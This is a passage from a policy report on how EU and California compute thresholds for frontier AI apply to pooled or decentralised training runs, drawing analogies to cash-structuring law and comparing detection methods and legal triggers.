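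The purpose matters because an honest pooled run can look from outside much like one divided deliberately. In the invented run of 100 contributors, each performs one-fiftieth of the compute that would meet the EU threshold, but only because each owns little hardware. Kryś and colleagues think low-communication training makes deliberate structuring much more feasible, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

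### What a division changes

A developer can divide training among sites, cloud providers, legal entities or stages. The EU and California both count compute per model, so most of these divisions hide the total without lowering it:

| What the developer divides | Effect on the model's legal total | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | None | Each site shows only part of the work |
| Cloud providers | None | Each provider's records show only part of the work |
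| Legal entities | None | In California, possibly whether anyone has duties |
| Stages of training | None in the EU; uncertain in California | Possibly whether anyone has duties |

Suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and rents a third of the computation from each of three cloud providers. Each provider sees 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40% of the EU threshold. The company must still notify the European Commission, as it would if it had rented everything from one provider.

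Dividing a training run among several companies can hide it, and in California it may also mean that none of them is a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the computing power that "the person" used. In the EU, spreading the hardware among subsidiaries doesn't help, because the definition of a provider doesn't depend on who owns the chips.

Dividing the training into stages does not lower the EU total, because the total includes the compute used to produce the model's starting weights. But if several independent developers modify a model in turn, it can be unclear which of them is the provider. The total under SB 53 is less certain, because the law counts only modifications that "the developer" applies, so the third developer in a chain could argue that the second one's work does not count toward the total.

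Some choices really do lower the legal total. A developer who stops training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP has stayed below the EU threshold, and one who trains four separate models and never merges them has four separate totals. Ansari repeats a list of four loopholes from earlier research:

- fine-tuning an existing model
- transferring abilities from a larger model, for example by distillation
- enlarging a model after its first training
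- using more computation when the model answers questions

The Commission's counting rules largely close the first and third routes, because the earlier compute stays in the total. The other two remain open, because the Commission excludes the compute used to train a distillation parent and does not count ordinary use as training. Better detection would not close them, since a developer can use both openly.

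### How the law treats divided cash deposits

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and two rules make it harder to avoid a report by splitting a deposit.

The regulation on the eCFR's *Aggregation* page requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's domestic branches count together. If a customer deposits $6,000 at one branch and $5,000 at another on the same day, and the bank knows about both deposits, it must report $11,000.

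FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003), a ruling from the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, concerns a customer who gave $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of the same money-transfer company. Neither agent knew about the other payment, but the company knew about both. FinCEN decided that the company had to file a currency transaction report because it knew the total was $14,000.

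The other rule makes the splitting itself a crime. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids structuring a transaction "for the purpose of evading" a reporting requirement, attempting to do so, or helping someone else do so. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

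The offence covers transactions with "one or more" institutions, so it applies even when no single institution has the records to add the transactions together. If someone deposits $7,000 at each of two unrelated banks, neither bank knows enough to file a report, but the depositor has committed a crime if they split the money to avoid a report.

Prosecutors have to prove only that the person meant to evade the report, not that the person knew splitting was illegal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, the Supreme Court did require proof of that knowledge in *Ratzlaf v. United States* in 1994, but Congress changed the law later that year.

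Congress created the offence of structuring in response to the laundering of drug money, but the US tax service often enforced it against other people. TIGTA, the inspector general that audits the tax service, examined a sample of structuring investigations. Of the 278 cases where it could determine the source of the money, 91% involved businesses and people who had obtained it legally. The tax service had been seizing money without filing criminal complaints, which left owners to prove their innocence, and TIGTA reports that many gave up.

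The IRS changed its policy on seizures for structuring in 2014, and Congress wrote the change into law in 2019. *Beyond Taxes*, by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against such seizures, reports that structuring accounted for over 25% of the IRS's seizures in 2012 and 0.5% in 2019.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, takes a milder approach. Article 13, reproduced in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*, forbids companies to divide their services to get around the Act's numerical thresholds. If the European Commission suspects this, it can demand information and still designate the company as a gatekeeper, a status that carries extra duties. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has no such clause, and neither does SB 53.

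### What an equivalent for compute would need

**A common identifier.** A compute regulator has to add up operations by model, but a cloud company's invoice identifies only the customer. Banks add up transactions by customer, and they must record exactly who the customer is. According to the US bank examiners' manual, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a bank has to write down a specific detail such as a driver's licence number, and "known customer" is not enough.

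The equivalent for compute would be a number for each training run. A coordinator would register the run and pass the number to its contributors, who would give it to any cloud company that rents them chips. If another group later continued training from the same weights, its registration would have to cite the earlier number, because the EU counts inherited compute toward its threshold.

Nobody would register a run that has no coordinator, but a hash of the starting weights could serve as its number, since every contributor begins with the same copy. Someone determined to evade the rules could leave out either kind of number, but a customer who gave a false number or knowingly omitted a required one would create evidence of intent.

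Under FinCEN's reasoning, the duty to aggregate compute would fall on the coordinator, who may be the only party that knows the total. The parallel isn't exact, because US law treats a money-transfer company's agents as part of the company, whereas contributors are independent of the coordinator.

The banking rule would need two changes. First, it would have to count compute over the whole life of the model, as the EU total already does, instead of over one day. A run that performs 10^25 FLOP in 91 days averages only about 10^23 a day. Second, the duty couldn't depend only on what the coordinator knows, because that would reward coordinators who kept no records. The EU requires providers to monitor their compute when they are near the threshold, but the AI Act places no such duty on cloud companies or large contributors.

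A minimum amount could exempt hobbyists from such a duty. Suppose contributors had to record the run's number only after supplying 10^23 FLOP, which is 1% of the EU threshold. One of the consumer cards in the invented ledger, running at 33 TFLOP/s, would take about 96 years to supply that much. A machine with eight B200s, running at the speed of Covenant-72B's contributors, would take about nine months. The coordinator would still count everyone's compute, so the minimum would not lower the model's total.

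**A test of intent.** A rule that punished only division "for the purpose of evading" a report would in principle spare volunteers who join because they want the model to exist or want to earn tokens. The American seizures show that this wording is not enough, because officials took people's money before anyone had proved that purpose. Seizing volunteers' computers on suspicion would repeat the mistake.

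Limiting the offence to people who arranged the division and knew that it would avoid a report would be safer. The division alone is weak evidence of this, since a company may use several sites because no single site has enough electricity, and a community may use hundreds because its members live in different places. Failing to disclose the total is much stronger evidence, and a coordinator who promptly reports an accurate total should have a complete defence. The Digital Markets Act also suggests a sensible order, in which the regulator demands information first and considers penalties after it has the answer.

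### What cloud companies can see

Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer rents and for how long. Heim, Fist and colleagues point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that this makes a divided run fairly easy to notice if all of it takes place at one provider. If several providers each host a part, none of them has records of the whole run. The paper proposes a technical system for sharing information without exposing customers' secrets. It warns that details of training runs are commercially sensitive and that sharing them could raise antitrust problems, since the providers are competitors.

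*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes customer checks modelled on those used by banks. Cloud companies would verify who is renting large amounts of compute and work together to find customers who split their purchases among several providers. The checks would need to cover a company's ultimate owners, because one person can rent through several shell companies. As Ansari describes the proposal, a provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

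The United States tried a limited version of this in Executive Order 14110, which called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

Even when a regulator can obtain a customer's cloud records, adding up the chips and hours gives only an upper bound on the size of a training run, according to the JRC's *Training Compute Thresholds*. The customer may have used some of that time for other work. Software can help tell training from other uses, and Ansari reports 95% accuracy in one set of experiments. Software that accurate would still raise many false alarms if large training runs are rare. Suppose a provider hosts 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are training runs, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It flags 95 training runs and 495 other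 jobs, so only about one flag in six is right. Nobody has systematically tested how well such software works against customers who try to deceive it, and its accuracy falls when training is spread across providers.

Seferis and Fist combine these records into a method for detecting structuring. They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
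- The providers record basic technical measurements of each job.
- They verify who their customers are.
- They share information about large jobs with one another or with a regulator.
- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

The method then looks for jobs that could belong to one training run, adds up their compute, and refers the customer for inspection if the total is too high. It is designed to miss fewer training runs, even if that means more false alarms. Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible and practical.

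They support the method by reasoning and did not test it on real cloud records. They also identify advances in decentralised training as the development that could defeat it. The experiments they considered had trained models with at most 1 billion parameters, and decentralised training has since produced Covenant-72B, which has more than 70 times as many.

The method has a simpler problem with honest pooled runs. It starts with one customer's identity and gathers that customer's jobs, but the contributors to a pooled run are different customers, with real names and no common owner. A cloud company could correctly verify the identities of all 100 contributors to the invented run and still not learn that they were training the same model. To connect them, it would need the run's number or the coordinator's records.

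*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that a developer deliberately evading detection would struggle to find more than ten providers with enough capacity, and that this will get harder as training runs grow. The argument is convincing when the developer wants to keep up with the frontier, but weaker when it only wants to pass a legal threshold undetected. The threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP while chips get faster, so reaching it takes less hardware over time.

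European regulators may also lack the legal powers they need. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and according to the JRC's *Training Compute Thresholds*, it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the authorities demand data from cloud companies or require them to check their customers. The paper suggests that AI developers could instead voluntarily ask their cloud companies to confirm how much compute the developers used. Contributors to a pooled run who rent their chips could do the same with little effort, and the coordinator could attach the confirmations to its notice to the Commission. The confirmations can support a declared total, but a developer who has declared nothing will not volunteer them.

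### Registries, chips, inspections and insiders

Ansari's April 2026 study rates 20 hardware-level methods of governing AI on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means working systems or prototypes exist, "near-term" means only engineering work remains, "requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means it is only a concept. The ratings come from published research, and a high rating does not mean the method would catch a determined evader.

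| Instrument | What it can show | Readiness | Privately owned and consumer hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Chip-hours per customer | Currently deployable | Misses both |
| Customer checks | Who is renting, and who owns the customer | Near-term | Misses both |
| Chip registry | Who owns which advanced AI chips | Near-term | Could cover private data centres; misses consumer cards |
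| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software; stronger versions require R&D | Only chips that support it |
| On-chip metering | Operations per chip | Requires R&D | Only future chips that include it |
| Inspections | The hardware and records at a known site | Currently deployable | Could cover private data centres; impractical for homes |
| Trade data | Flows of chips between countries | Currently deployable | Shows shipments, not individual users |
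| Whistleblowers | Whatever insiders know | Not rated | Can cover both |

**Chip registries.** A registry would give every advanced AI chip an identity and track it from the factory until its destruction. Fewer than two dozen factories made chips of the relevant generation in 2023, so registration could start there. The registry would show who owned a chip but not what it was used for. For the invented run, it would list 100 small owners without showing that they were working together. It would be more useful for checking a declared run, because a regulator could compare the coordinator's list of hardware with the registered owners.

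**Location verification** uses servers at known places to send a chip a coded question and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. It could show that a chip was in a particular country, which matters for export controls and sometimes for deciding whose law applies, but not that chips in two countries had trained the same model.

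**On-chip metering.** Chips that counted their own operations and reported them securely would come closest to measuring training compute directly. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for operations, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. By one estimate, a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If the work had started in April 2026, metered chips would become common sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Each chip would report only its own count, so a regulator would still need to know which chips had worked on which model.

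Some chips also have a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area that protects code and data even from the machine's owner. A developer might one day use it to prove, without revealing the model, that a run had stayed below 10^25 FLOP. Ansari rates this use as requiring research and development.

Inspectors can already visit data centres, although visits take a lot of work and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors also need to know which sites to visit. The JRC's *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests that regulators keep a map of large clusters and their owners, based on public announcements, compulsory disclosures and chip sellers' reports of large sales. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s.

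Such a map helps to find undeclared runs because few organisations own enough chips in one place to pass the threshold alone. It is less useful when organisations pool their compute, since each contributor's cluster may be too small to appear on the map. Electricity use can also reveal a large data centre, but it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from weather simulation, and nobody has published an error rate for the method.

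**Financial records.** At mid-2026 rental prices, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $34 million, and spending on that scale usually leaves invoices, bank transfers or records of chip purchases. Customs data can also show unusual flows of chips into a country. Volunteers who use their own machines leave much less evidence, because each pays only a little more for electricity and nobody pays for the run as a whole. But if a project pays its contributors in blockchain tokens, the public ledger shows the payments whatever hardware they used. The ledger lists accounts rather than people, so it can reveal a large run without identifying who took part.

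**Whistleblowers.** The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The JRC's *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends protected channels for employees of AI developers and cloud companies. The directive also covers volunteers who learn of a breach through work-related activities, but it is unclear whether someone who lends a graphics card to a project would qualify.

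A secret pooled run should be more exposed to whistleblowers than a secret company run, because people at many organisations know it exists. But most contributors know only about their own share. The coordinator's staff are more likely to know the total, so a regulator should make sure they can report it safely.

### Privately owned and consumer hardware

The detection methods closest to being put into use depend on cloud companies, so they miss anyone who trains on their own machines. Registries and inspections could cover many of the companies and universities that have their own data centres. Consumer graphics cards are harder to cover, because a registry of advanced AI chips would leave them out and inspectors cannot reasonably visit thousands of homes. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rahman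 (2026) warns that developers may arrange their hardware to avoid registration and monitoring, and recommends countermeasures that include whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting.

A volunteer run that needs thousands of strangers has to advertise, so a regulator can read its website, follow its public ledger and perhaps join it. A small group of organisations that own their data centres is probably more worrying, because it has no reason to recruit in public and would be much harder to find. If the group releases its model in the EU, the regulator can at least start from the model and ask its provider how it was trained. An insider may be the only realistic source if the group keeps the model private.

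Wider monitoring would also seriously intrude on privacy. Records of cloud use can reveal a company's plans, and sharing them between Europe and the United States raises questions under data-protection law. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with identifiers, which would reveal less but still let someone link all of a customer's activity. A chip registry would give governments a list of who owns powerful computers, and Ansari repeats a warning that oppressive officials could misuse it.

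Monitoring consumer hardware is hard to justify. In the invented ledger, 2,000 hobbyists supplied a total of 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.7% of the EU threshold. To measure that amount directly, a regulator would have to monitor 2,000 privately owned machines. The coordinator's token log would provide the same figure without revealing anything about their owners. The JRC's experts would reserve satellite images, energy tracking and similar monitoring for high-risk organisations suspected of persistent false reporting. Monitoring home computers should have to meet a test at least as strict.

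## Choosing a legal trigger that fits pooled training

Whoever drafts or revises a law can avoid some of this monitoring by choosing its trigger well. The trigger is the fact that makes the law's duties apply, such as a compute total or a release. For pooled training, it has to pick out the models that deserve attention and also lead to somebody who can carry out the duties. Six triggers do this with varying success:

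| Trigger | Approved-contributor run | Open-entry run | Coordinator-free run | Cost to a small project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per model, with a duty to aggregate | Catches it | Catches it if the project logs tokens | Covers the model, but nobody has the duty | A token log |
| Size of a hardware cluster | Catches only contributors with big clusters | Same | Same | None if the limit is high, severe if it is low |
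| Company size or spending | Catches rich coordinators | Mostly misses it, unless the law values donated compute | Misses it | Little |
| Measured capability | Catches it after training | Catches it after contributors have the weights | Identifies the model but no responsible party | Evaluations |
| Release | Catches the publisher | Same | May catch an outsider who uploads the model | A short report |
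| Named coordinator | Catches it | Catches it | Reaches only large contributors | A registration form |

### Compute per model, with a duty to aggregate

The smallest revision keeps the existing compute threshold and adds two sentences to the law. The first would count all the computation used to train the model, regardless of who owns the hardware, as the EU already does. The second would treat anyone who directs the training as having used all of that computation. This would remove most of the doubt in California, where the coordinator of the hypothetical run with 200 contributors would clearly be a frontier developer. If a run had no coordinator, the second sentence would not apply to anyone.

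When groups train a model one after another, a law could also make a group responsible for its version if the total compute is above the threshold and the group itself added at least 1% of the threshold. In the earlier European example, group B took group A's model from 8.0 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP and was not covered by the one-third rule. The 1% rule would make group B responsible because it added 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than the 10^23 FLOP required. A hobbyist who added 2 × 10^22 FLOP would not be responsible.

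The drawback is that the rule would also cover many modest modifications of large models. At mid-2026 rental prices, 10^23 FLOP costs about $340,000. A startup can afford that, but evaluating and securing somebody else's large model may cost it much more. A group that adds less than a third of the original compute should therefore only have to file a notice.

The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions another option, a lower threshold for open models, since other people can train them further. For the EU, the natural choice would be 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Above that point, a single modification can bring a model's total compute past the existing threshold while staying too small to trigger the one-third rule. Under the lower threshold, group A would already have duties. Longer chains of small modifications could still avoid triggering any duties, and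 open projects would face duties earlier than closed ones.

### Limits on hardware clusters

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. Its interim definition covered only machines that were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", linked by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and theoretically capable of 10^20 operations per second, which is about the peak 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s.

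Pooled runs fail every part of this definition. Their machines are in different places, communicate over ordinary internet connections, and have far too little computing capacity. A Covenant-72B contributor with eight B200s had less than 0.02% of the required capacity, and even Folding@home at its peak reached only 2.4%.

The definition would also have missed a single company with several sites. Suppose a company has 60,000 H100s at each of five sites. No site reaches the limit, but at 40% utilisation the five together could perform 10^26 FLOP in under ten days. Removing the location wording would help here because one owner can add up its own chips, but the contributors to a pooled run have no common owner to do this.

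A much lower limit does reach pooled contributors. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The minimum equipment for contributing to Covenant-72B was eight B200s, which equal about 18 H100s by peak 16-bit speed, so even the smallest contributors would have had to move their equipment to a monitored facility.

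This limit still doesn't stop people from pooling clusters that are each small enough to fall below it. One site with 16 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, but 100 such sites together could do it in 18 days. Scher and colleagues therefore combine the cluster limit with limits on total training compute. They would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Under these rules, Covenant-72B would have needed approval, and Marin's model would have been illegal.

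Small organisations would bear a severe burden. A university with 24 H100s would have to move them to a monitored facility even if it used them only for small experiments. Scher and colleagues accept such burdens because they want to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities, which they think could cause human extinction. A legislature that only wants transparency reports would find these burdens hard to justify.

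### Company size and spending

A law can attach duties to companies instead of models. The proposed ballot initiative *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* lists measures of size such as a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, annual AI research spending above $500 million, and more than 500 employees working on AI. This test exempts small companies and is fairly easy to check from financial records. It misses a collective whose members supply the hardware, because the coordinator may have few employees and almost no money.

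Spending is a better measure than revenue for pooled runs if the law values donated compute. California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* did this. Its main test required more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, and it also valued later fine-tuning at average cloud prices. Donated compute would therefore have counted at market rates, even though nobody paid for it.

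Pooled runs reach a dollar threshold with less compute than company runs do, because their chips often do less work per hour. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million, using rental prices it calls optimistic. At Covenant-72B's speed and mid-2026 rental prices, the same amount would cost $340 million. Used alone, a $100 million limit would therefore be reached at about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP for an efficient company and 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP for a pooled project.

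The limit in FLOP would also rise as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite research in which the number of operations a dollar buys doubled every 2.1 years. At that rate, a fixed budget buys ten times as much compute after seven years. The rising limit would keep small developers exempt from the law's duties, but it would also exempt increasingly capable models.

### Capability and release

Measured capability is closer than training compute to what lawmakers care about. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), from the technology policy think tank Center for Data Innovation, proposes that Congress have a federal standards body write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. A capability test does not depend on who owned the chips or whether anyone counted the tokens. It could cover a strong model like Teutonic-I, whose compute is unknown,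 and leave out one like Consilience, which performed poorly for its compute.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives several reasons not to rely on capability alone. Testers have no standard method and can hardly prove that a model *lacks* an ability, and a developer can train a model to do badly on known tests. In-depth testing is also expensive, which is hard on small projects. Another reason in the article is that outsiders need access to the model, but this matters less for open pooled models because a regulator can download the weights and run the tests itself.

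Timing is a bigger problem in open-entry runs because every contributor to a run like Covenant-72B's already has a copy of the model, whereas a company that finds a dangerous ability can keep its model private. A capability rule for these runs would need tests at fixed points during training, and the law would have to specify in advance which runs need them, probably by using a compute threshold as well.

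A release trigger is less burdensome. If the duty is to publish a short report, as it is for smaller developers under SB 53, a volunteer project can comply in an afternoon. A regulator can also start with whoever uploaded the model, though that person may have had no part in the training. The trigger misses any model that its makers don't release.

Drafters would also have to decide whether giving the weights to contributors counts as a release. SB 53 excludes sharing a model mainly for development, which makes sense when a coordinator knows the recipients. If anyone can join and download the weights, the model is practically public from the first round. But Covenant-72B had over 6,000 rounds, and requiring a report for each would be excessive. One report before contributors can join, with updates at major checkpoints, would be enough.

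### A named coordinator

A law could require every run above a certain size to have a named person or organisation responsible for it. The EU and California laws have no such rule for pooled runs. The cutoff could be well below the main threshold, because registering is a small burden.

The EU could, for example, set the registration threshold at 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $3.4 million at mid-2026 rental prices. That is twice Covenant-72B's total, so no pooled run with a published total would have had to register. A run that performed 10^25 FLOP at a steady rate over 91 days would pass the registration threshold on the tenth day, leaving the regulator almost 12 weeks to ask questions before the run crossed the main threshold. The run could also receive the run number proposed earlier when it is registered, and the registration could state the token target and who will keep the records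 if the project breaks up.

The coordinator must have some real control over the run, or a project could name a volunteer with no money or influence. A workable test is whether the person can stop the official run from accepting updates. Contributors might still copy the weights and continue without the coordinator, but the copy would then be a new run with its own registration.

A run without a coordinator has no one to register it, so the rule would have to apply to contributors. It could forbid anyone to supply more than 10^23 FLOP to a run that they know should have been registered and has not been. There is a precedent for putting duties on suppliers, as CSIS notes that SB 1047 covered compute providers and auditors as well as developers. The rule would still miss a run made up of several hundred small contributors. Lowering the limit enough to catch them would expose hobbyists to penalties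 for lending a graphics card, which seems unjustified while such runs remain hypothetical.

The best legal trigger for pooled training is probably a per-model compute total combined with registration of a named coordinator. A regulator can use the total to identify the model and the registration to find someone to ask about it, without monitoring contributors' machines.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

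Some critics would drop compute thresholds altogether. The policy writer Dean Ball (2024), in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, argued that they would not last. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more developers, including startups. If lawmakers raise it, the abilities that worried them soon appear in models below the new threshold, because developers also learn to do more with less compute. Ball's example was that 8-billion-parameter models matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its release. Models that reason at length before answering further weaken the link between training compute and ability, since some of their ability comes from computation after training.

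Ball's newest objection concerned decentralised training. The US government was then considering a rule requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers who train large models. Ball expected that rule to use a compute threshold. Evaders would then know how small to make each piece of a run, and three or four pieces might be enough to stay under the threshold.

The objection is strong against limits per data centre or per customer, but weaker against a limit per model, because dividing the work doesn't change the model's total compute. The difficulty with a per-model limit is that the government may never see that total, as Ball also pointed out.

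According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz replied that only about a dozen companies owned data centres that could supply enough compute for a frontier model, even across several sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases and have cloud companies share information about customers who split their work. Their reply answers the worry about frontier developers, but a pooled run can pass a fixed legal threshold with far less hardware than a frontier model needs.

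Heim and Koessler defend thresholds on more general grounds. Compute predicts a model's loss, loss predicts its abilities, and abilities predict its risk, but each link is imperfect. They therefore call compute a very crude proxy for risk and would mostly use it to trigger notification and closer examination. They compare this approach with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not a particular platform is harmful. They would update the threshold to account for cheaper compute and better algorithms.

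They also argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute usually gets a weaker model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* largely agrees, but warns that companies may find creative ways to count their compute. It mentions proposals to monitor compute use below the threshold for signs of structuring or outsourcing.

In the essay, Ball partly concedes the first-filter argument. Ball accepts thresholds as a temporary way to get a few large companies to talk to the government, but objects to using them for lasting rules that impose costs. Heim and Koessler would also keep the most burdensome duties for models that fail a closer examination, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether a threshold can stay useful for long.

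In a pooled run, training compute doesn't indicate the coordinator's resources, because the resources belong to the contributors. A coordinator could pass 10^25 FLOP with a staff of five and no money for evaluations. One of Heim and Koessler's arguments for using compute, that a high threshold spares developers who can't afford to comply, therefore doesn't apply to pooled training. This is another reason to keep the first duties light.

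Events since 2024 have supported parts of both positions. Ball didn't know whether training could be divided among data centres with different owners, and thought a run on millions of personal devices unlikely. Independent owners have since trained single models together, as with INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, and Pluralis has used consumer cards. INTELLECT-2 also confirmed Transformer's warning that reinforcement learning would be easier to spread out. But the largest pooled run is still below a twentieth of the EU threshold. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the fate of the proposed customer-identity rule became uncertain after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, because all actions taken under that order came up for review.

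The prediction about cheaper compute has held up better. The Center for Data Innovation reports that no model exceeded 10^26 FLOP when the Biden administration chose that threshold in 2023, and that Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. It cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Lawmakers still use thresholds, and the argument about small developers continues. In October 2026, the investor David Sacks objected that a draft federal bill with a 10^25 threshold would eventually cover much smaller startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

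So far, cheaper compute and better algorithms have done much more to weaken the thresholds than pooled training has.

### Adjusting the count for inefficiency

Since pooled training can get less capability from each operation, a law could discount its total. By the formula derived from Epoch AI's figures, a run with $n$ contributors would then cross the EU threshold at

$$T_n = 10^{25} \times n^{0.195} \text{ FLOP}$$

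With 350 contributors, the threshold would be about 3.1 × 10^25, and with 10,000 it would be 6 × 10^25. The argument for raising the threshold with the number of contributors is fairness, because models with similar abilities would have similar duties.

However, the exponent is a rough extrapolation and would need updating whenever training methods improved. The discount would also give companies a reason to invent contributors, which a raw count does not. A company could divide one data centre among 350 accounts and more than triple the compute it could use before the presumption applied.

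The discount is a form of *effective compute*, a measure that adjusts the raw total for how well a training method uses compute. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute for now. Researchers have not agreed which performance measure to base it on, and nobody can calculate it reliably before training. If it is based on a benchmark, a developer can lower the result by making the model do badly on it.

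Legal thresholds count a company's training run in full, even when its data or settings are poor. It is simpler to count every operation equally and let a provider show afterwards that its model is weak, as the EU already allows. California could add a similar procedure.

### Changing the numbers

In the EU, the Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act under Article 51(3) when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler point out that these have different effects. Better algorithms make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to keep covering the same level of ability. More efficient hardware doesn't change what the model can do, but it lets more people afford to train it, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to spare small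 developers. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the Commission has used this power.

California's procedure is slower but covers more than the compute threshold. Every year, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, so it could propose the missing sentence about people who direct training on other people's hardware. The department must consider international standards and comments from the open-source community, among others, and align with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. It accepted public comments until 1 June 2026.

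The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, but California's list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no filing yet. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change the definitions without waiting for the Legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

A law could instead let the threshold move automatically. Heim and Koessler describe one that stays at a tenth of the training compute of the highest-compute model. In December 2025, the largest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models, so this threshold would have been about 100 times the compute of those runs. It would keep most pooled projects out of the law for years, but a coordinator starting a long run could not be sure where the threshold would be at the end, which makes it harder to plan around than a fixed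 number with a scheduled review.

California is also considering rules that depend less on a numerical threshold. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, independent testing during and after training, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The announcement gives no new compute threshold, and the recommendations are not yet law.

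Applying these proposals to pooled training would make a responsible coordinator even more important, because a shutdown order has to go to somebody who can stop the run. In an approved-contributor run, the coordinator can stop accepting updates and tell every contributor to switch off. In an open-entry run, it can stop the official version, but contributors who already have the weights can continue. A drafter who wants shutdown to work would have to require that controls on who receives the weights be in place before training starts, which would end open entry for any run the rule covers.
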